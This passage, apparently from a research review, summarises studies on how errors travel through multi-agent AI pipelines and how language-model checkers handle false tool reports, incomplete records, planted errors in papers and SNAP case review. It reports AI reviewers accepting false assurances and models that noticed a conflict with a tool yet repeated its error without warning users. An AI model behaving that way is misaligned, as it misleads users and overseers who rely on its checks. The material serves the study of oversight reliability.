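Recording sources was the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, more than any other safeguard, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have rejected the invented ones. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the error was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the error after being restored.

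Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages are upper limits on what each could catch. A judge may read the ignored evidence and still fail to see that it matters. People have not yet checked Claude's records. In 59% of the 88 runs, the starting point Claude recorded was within one step of the step human annotators had called decisive, though the two are defined differently.

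In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A later program would have received an ordinary-looking answer with no sign that the run had crashed. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of the 25 failures. Fixing this problem is simpler than building a better judge, because the software only has to pass on the error message instead of an answer.

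### Older models and planted errors

Most of these results come from models well behind the best ones of late 2026, and stronger models catch more errors. When Singh and Pawar had several models check the Researcher's figures without the filings, LLaMA-3-70B caught 51.4% of the planted errors and the newer Qwen3.5 caught 87.0%. They predict that Qwen's catch rate would fall to between 60% and 65% by the last stage, but they did not measure it. Qwen caught 98% of the altered percentages and 86% of the altered dollar amounts, which are harder to recognise as implausible. A better model may have learned more about what a company's costs should be, and may even have memorised a published filing, but it cannot verify what a supplier charged on an unpublished invoice without seeing the invoice.

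The effects of coordination may vary more between models. Kim and colleagues also tested three models released after those in their main study on a web-research benchmark. Independent agents succeeded 35% of the time with GPT-5.2, compared with 45% for a single agent. They did slightly better than a single agent with Gemini 3 Pro (40% compared with 36%) and Gemini 3 Flash (36% compared with 34%). A company should therefore not choose an arrangement based on the 17.2 figure.

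Planting errors in a chain of models measures how far errors travel, but not how often models make them. Suppose each report uses 20 figures and the first model gets 0.5% of them wrong. At the survival rates in the Snowball study, a wrong figure would reach about one report in 16 without checks and one in 62 with a check at each handoff. If the first model made a tenth as many errors, both rates would fall to about a tenth, even if the remaining errors travelled just as far.

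Real errors may also spread differently from planted ones. Singh and Pawar's program changed figures at random, whereas a model might take a figure from the wrong year's column. That figure would look plausible, and a second model reading the same filing might make the same mistake. Singh and Pawar also did not test changes of less than 5%, which are harder to notice but often matter less. However, Cuadron and Gupta found that real errors can spread too, when coding agents built on their own unnoticed mistakes.

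A company can measure how errors pass through its own chain by collecting errors its current model has made, reinserting them at the first step, and counting how many reach the end. It should also look for their consequences, such as a false growth rate, and count how often the checks flag correct figures.

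## Language models as checkers of tools and documents

A language model can check another program's output at any handoff, often with the help of an analysis tool's report or a register of which documents are still in force. If the report or register is wrong, the model may accept it, much as the students in Skitka's flight simulator study followed false directives.

*Trusting the Tool* tested this in 16,572 audits of short C and C++ functions. In each audit, a model decided whether a function contained a security flaw. The study used eleven configurations of models from four vendors and 916 pairs of real functions, each made up of a flawed version and the developers' repaired version.

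### False assurances and false alarms

One pair consists of a flawed and a repaired version of a function from a video-processing program. In simplified form, the function reads a number from a file and uses it as a position in a table, where valid positions run from 0 to 255. The flawed version rejects numbers above 255 but accepts negative ones, so the program can reach memory outside the table. The repaired version rejects both on line 11. The researchers changed only the notes that came with the code.

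| Version | Kind of note | Content of the note | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | True | Nothing stops the number from being negative | Vulnerable |
| Flawed | False assurance | Line 12 checks that the number is not negative | Vulnerable |
| Repaired | True | Line 11 rejects negative numbers | Safe |
| Repaired | False alarm | Nothing stops the number from being negative | Safe |

Line 12 only returns −1, so anyone who reads it can see that the assurance is false. The true and false notes are about the same operation, so a difference in verdicts comes from the falsehood, not from the presence of a note.

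The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed versions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. False assurances also significantly reduced detection for four of the seven models the researchers later tested, by as much as 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration. Deepseek-chat even did better with them, correctly clearing 79% of the repaired versions, compared with 67% with true notes. The alarm seems to have pointed the model to the right operation, where it found the check.

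In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers separately asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it left most false assurances undisputed in an ordinary audit, although it could usually refute them when asked to check.

In the same test, it also rejected 45% of the true concerns, so careful checking does not fully explain its resistance to alarms. Assurances may also be somewhat harder to refute, since a model can disprove an alarm by finding one check but has to establish that a check is missing to disprove an assurance. On 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm for 48 of the repaired versions and every false assurance for 36 of the flawed ones.

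Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a false alarm cannot push a model much further if it already calls nearly every function vulnerable. The researchers therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts towards the notes' own claims:

- **Assurance shift** = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true note), for flawed versions.
- **Alarm shift** = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true note), for repaired versions.
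- **Asymmetry** = assurance shift − alarm shift.

For the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 16 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 24. One of the seven, Kimi K2.6, labelled most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

This resembles Alberdi's mammogram study, in which readers recalled fewer cancers when the computer had not marked them. It differs from the flight simulator study, in which students readily followed false prompts to act. The models' errors are also harder to excuse than the students', because the models had the code in front of them, while the students were also handling a joystick.

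### Records with missing entries

A tool can give a false assurance because its data are incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer standards often replace. Four models checked answers that cited a standard as current on a given date. The models received the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited standard and a related one, and in some versions also a line from a record of replacements.

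The researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each model caught.

| Model | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A simple program that looked up each standard in the incomplete record would have caught none of the 24, so Gemini and Gemma added almost nothing to the record where it needed a second check. The number caught also fell when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true.

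The record was still useful when it was right. With a complete record, the models caught nearly every outdated citation. Without a complete record, they sometimes wrongly objected to a standard that a newer standard had amended but not replaced. This happened only when the two standards had nearly identical titles.

Some models detect a conflict but leave it out of their answer. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report that the record conflicted with the evidence, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other models rarely or never did. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found a similar gap when they altered what tools returned to 14 models. The models repeated plausible wrong answers from a web search 68% of the time, and 56% of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without the search.

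In a calculation task, when two Qwen models that reason in writing gave the tool's wrong number, they had first mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs. Across the search and calculation tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a tool's error included a warning to the user. Knowingly setting aside contrary evidence was the least common way the Berlin students arrived at an error.

### Sceptical instructions and separate checks

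One remedy is to tell the model that its tools can be wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, the most promising instruction presented each assurance as a tool's report that the model still had to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%. Chance probably inflated this gain, because the researchers had chosen the instruction as the best of four approaches on the same 83 functions. On functions not used for that choice, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which was not statistically significant.

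Printing the cited line of code beside each claim did not help either, even though the line visibly lacked the check. Removing all assurances did not change detection in cases where the assurances had been false, and lowered it by 10 points where they had been true.

A procedure with two separate calls to the model worked better:

1. The first call receives the code and the tool's claims. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the lines that decide it.
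2. A program keeps the confirmed claims, labels the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones under a heading stating that the code contradicts them.
3. The second call audits the function with these revised notes.

The researchers fixed this procedure in advance and tested it once, on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84% with false assurances and fell by 5 points with true notes, but neither change was statistically significant. The procedure doubles the number of calls, so a company should test it on its own model before paying for it.

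In earlier trials, listing the refuted claims worked better than silently deleting them. Having the model audit the code before it saw any notes raised detection under false assurances by only about 5 points.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) also breaks a text into claims, here the factual premises behind comments in peer reviews. In one collection, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Among the 5% of comments the system rated most suspicious, errors were two to three times as common as in a random selection. When GPT-5.5 judged each comment as a whole, its selection did little better than chance. But even at best, about six in seven of the system's flags were false alarms.

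Instructions sometimes help models catch errors. When warned that the record might omit replacements, three of Shah's four models again caught most of the errors they had begun to miss, but their false alarms also returned. The warning may have helped more than general scepticism because it told the models exactly what kind of error to look for. In Yang's experiments, telling models to verify conflicting results reduced the share of errors they repeated from 75% to 70% for web searches and from 40% to 30% for calculations. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), researchers gave models that grade answers a random score, presented as an earlier evaluation. Shah and colleagues report that telling the models to disregard the score did not remove its influence.

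A model also needs something to check against. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the code assigned to an invented item. When the only record naming the item was wrong, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record was labelled as unchecked. Its only alternative to accepting the record was to decline to answer. In a separate run with a reliable lookup tool, the model used the tool in all 144 trials and answered correctly every time. The two runs differed in other ways, and the task was artificial.

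### How many figures an AI reviewer looks up

A model may not consult a source it is given. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave small Qwen models a classification tool and a separate signal of when its labels might be wrong. The largest model could make six calls per query, but in 83% of queries it made only one, to get the label, and never looked at the warning signal. These models are weak by late-2026 standards, but stronger ones also decide how much to check.

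In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) measured this decision directly. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked one-page briefs that another model had written from company filings. Each brief gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and Lijo changed one figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a financial statement at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure in a brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes.

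Lijo first fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. If a share q of briefs contain an error, and n lookups catch a share c of those errors, the expected cost per brief in minutes is

3n + 600 × q × (1 − c).

The table applies this formula to Lijo's catch rates.

| Lookups | Errors caught | Cost if 2% of briefs are wrong | Cost if 5% are wrong | Cost if 10% are wrong |
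|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 11.2 | 23.4 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 48% | 15.2 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

When the reviewer could choose how many lookups to make, it made more as the stated error rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either none or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half of reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked everything in all of them. The switch happened near 4.5%, where checking everything costs the same as checking nothing. A single lookup would have cost slightly less at 2% and 5%, but the reviewer could not have known the catch rates in the table.

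This policy depends on the stated error rate being right. In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in escaped errors.

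Telling the model to treat the stated record as unverified barely changed the result. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing.

The reviewer's choice was reasonable if the 3% was true, since the expected loss from not checking was only 18 minutes. In all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Its failure was not looking, a simpler failure than that of the many Berlin students who had opened the right readings and still missed the error. Lijo tested only one reviewer model, though, and comparing two printed figures is easier than diagnosing a fault.

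A company can estimate the error rate by auditing drafts. If n audited drafts contain no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 4.5%, it needs about 67 drafts in a row without an error. The model that wrote Lijo's briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so at these prices the review could have been skipped for that task. When the reviewer had no information about the error rate, it checked every line of 20 unaltered briefs and found nothing to correct. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

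### Pooling several AI reviewers

A reviewer of a scientific paper has to decide what could be wrong, without a list of figures to look up. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high level of reasoning, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93.

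Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems. The different systems still missed some of the same errors. If the eleven systems Litvak lists had missed errors independently, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

The seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed a statement that the paper reported all measures and exclusions, along with the preregistration details, which record what researchers planned before they collected data. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers reported only their favourable results. A careful reviewer would ask about them, even though the remaining text contains no errors.

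Pooling the systems also gives people more comments to read, and Litvak did not measure how many were false positives. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many must have been duplicates. The catch rates are also specific to these planted errors, which Litvak made harder after the models had caught nearly all of an easier first set. Litvak used another language model to identify which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of its results.

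Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false positives. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and gave twelve review systems both the altered and unaltered copies. The best system caught 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. The researchers excluded vague or debatable complaints from these rates, although such complaints would also take up an author's time.

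The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

Outside evidence helped where the models lacked knowledge. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, had to retrieve cited papers and compare them with the text. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature seems better.

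### Reviewing cases that the AI did not flag

A missing statement in a psychology paper and an undisclosed job on a benefits application pose the same problem for a checker, because neither leaves a visible mistake. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated the effect of this problem on SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. In the data, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, D.C.) were at or above that level.

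The simulation compares three ways for experienced staff to review cases before payment:

| Review method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Check only the discrepancies that an AI flags | 19 of 27 |
| Search the cases that a statistical model rates as riskiest | 25 of 27 |
| Check the AI's flags, then search unflagged cases in order of risk | 26 of 27 |

A reviewer can check a flag quickly because they know where to look. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case without a flag takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. As a result, searching by risk alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combined method in places where both reached the target.

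Flags alone, however, can remove at most about 64% of the errors detectable from the case file, because the simulated AI flags 80% of them and reviewers correct 80% of those it flags. A state with a 9% error rate has to remove a third of its errors to reach 6%, which flags alone can achieve only if at least about 52% of its error money is detectable from the file. Flags alone were enough in California, but in Massachusetts the state was still above the threshold after reviewers had checked every flag.

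A more sensitive AI would not help much. When Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI flagged every detectable error, flags alone brought 21 jurisdictions below 6% instead of 19. The number rose to 27 when the AI could also detect information that applicants had withheld or never reported, but detecting this would require evidence from outside the case file.

The combined method failed only in Washington, D.C., partly because reviewers didn't search the rest of a case that had one flag. Letting them search the unflagged parts too brought all 27 below the threshold, but usually cost more elsewhere.

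No AI flagged any real cases in this study, so the detection rates are assumptions. The main comparison held when Chohlas-Wood varied them, but the simulation also assumes that reviewers search an unflagged case as thoroughly as they would without an AI. Alberdi's results with mammogram readers suggest that they search it less thoroughly. If the absence of a flag reassures reviewers, they will find fewer of the errors that the AI misses.
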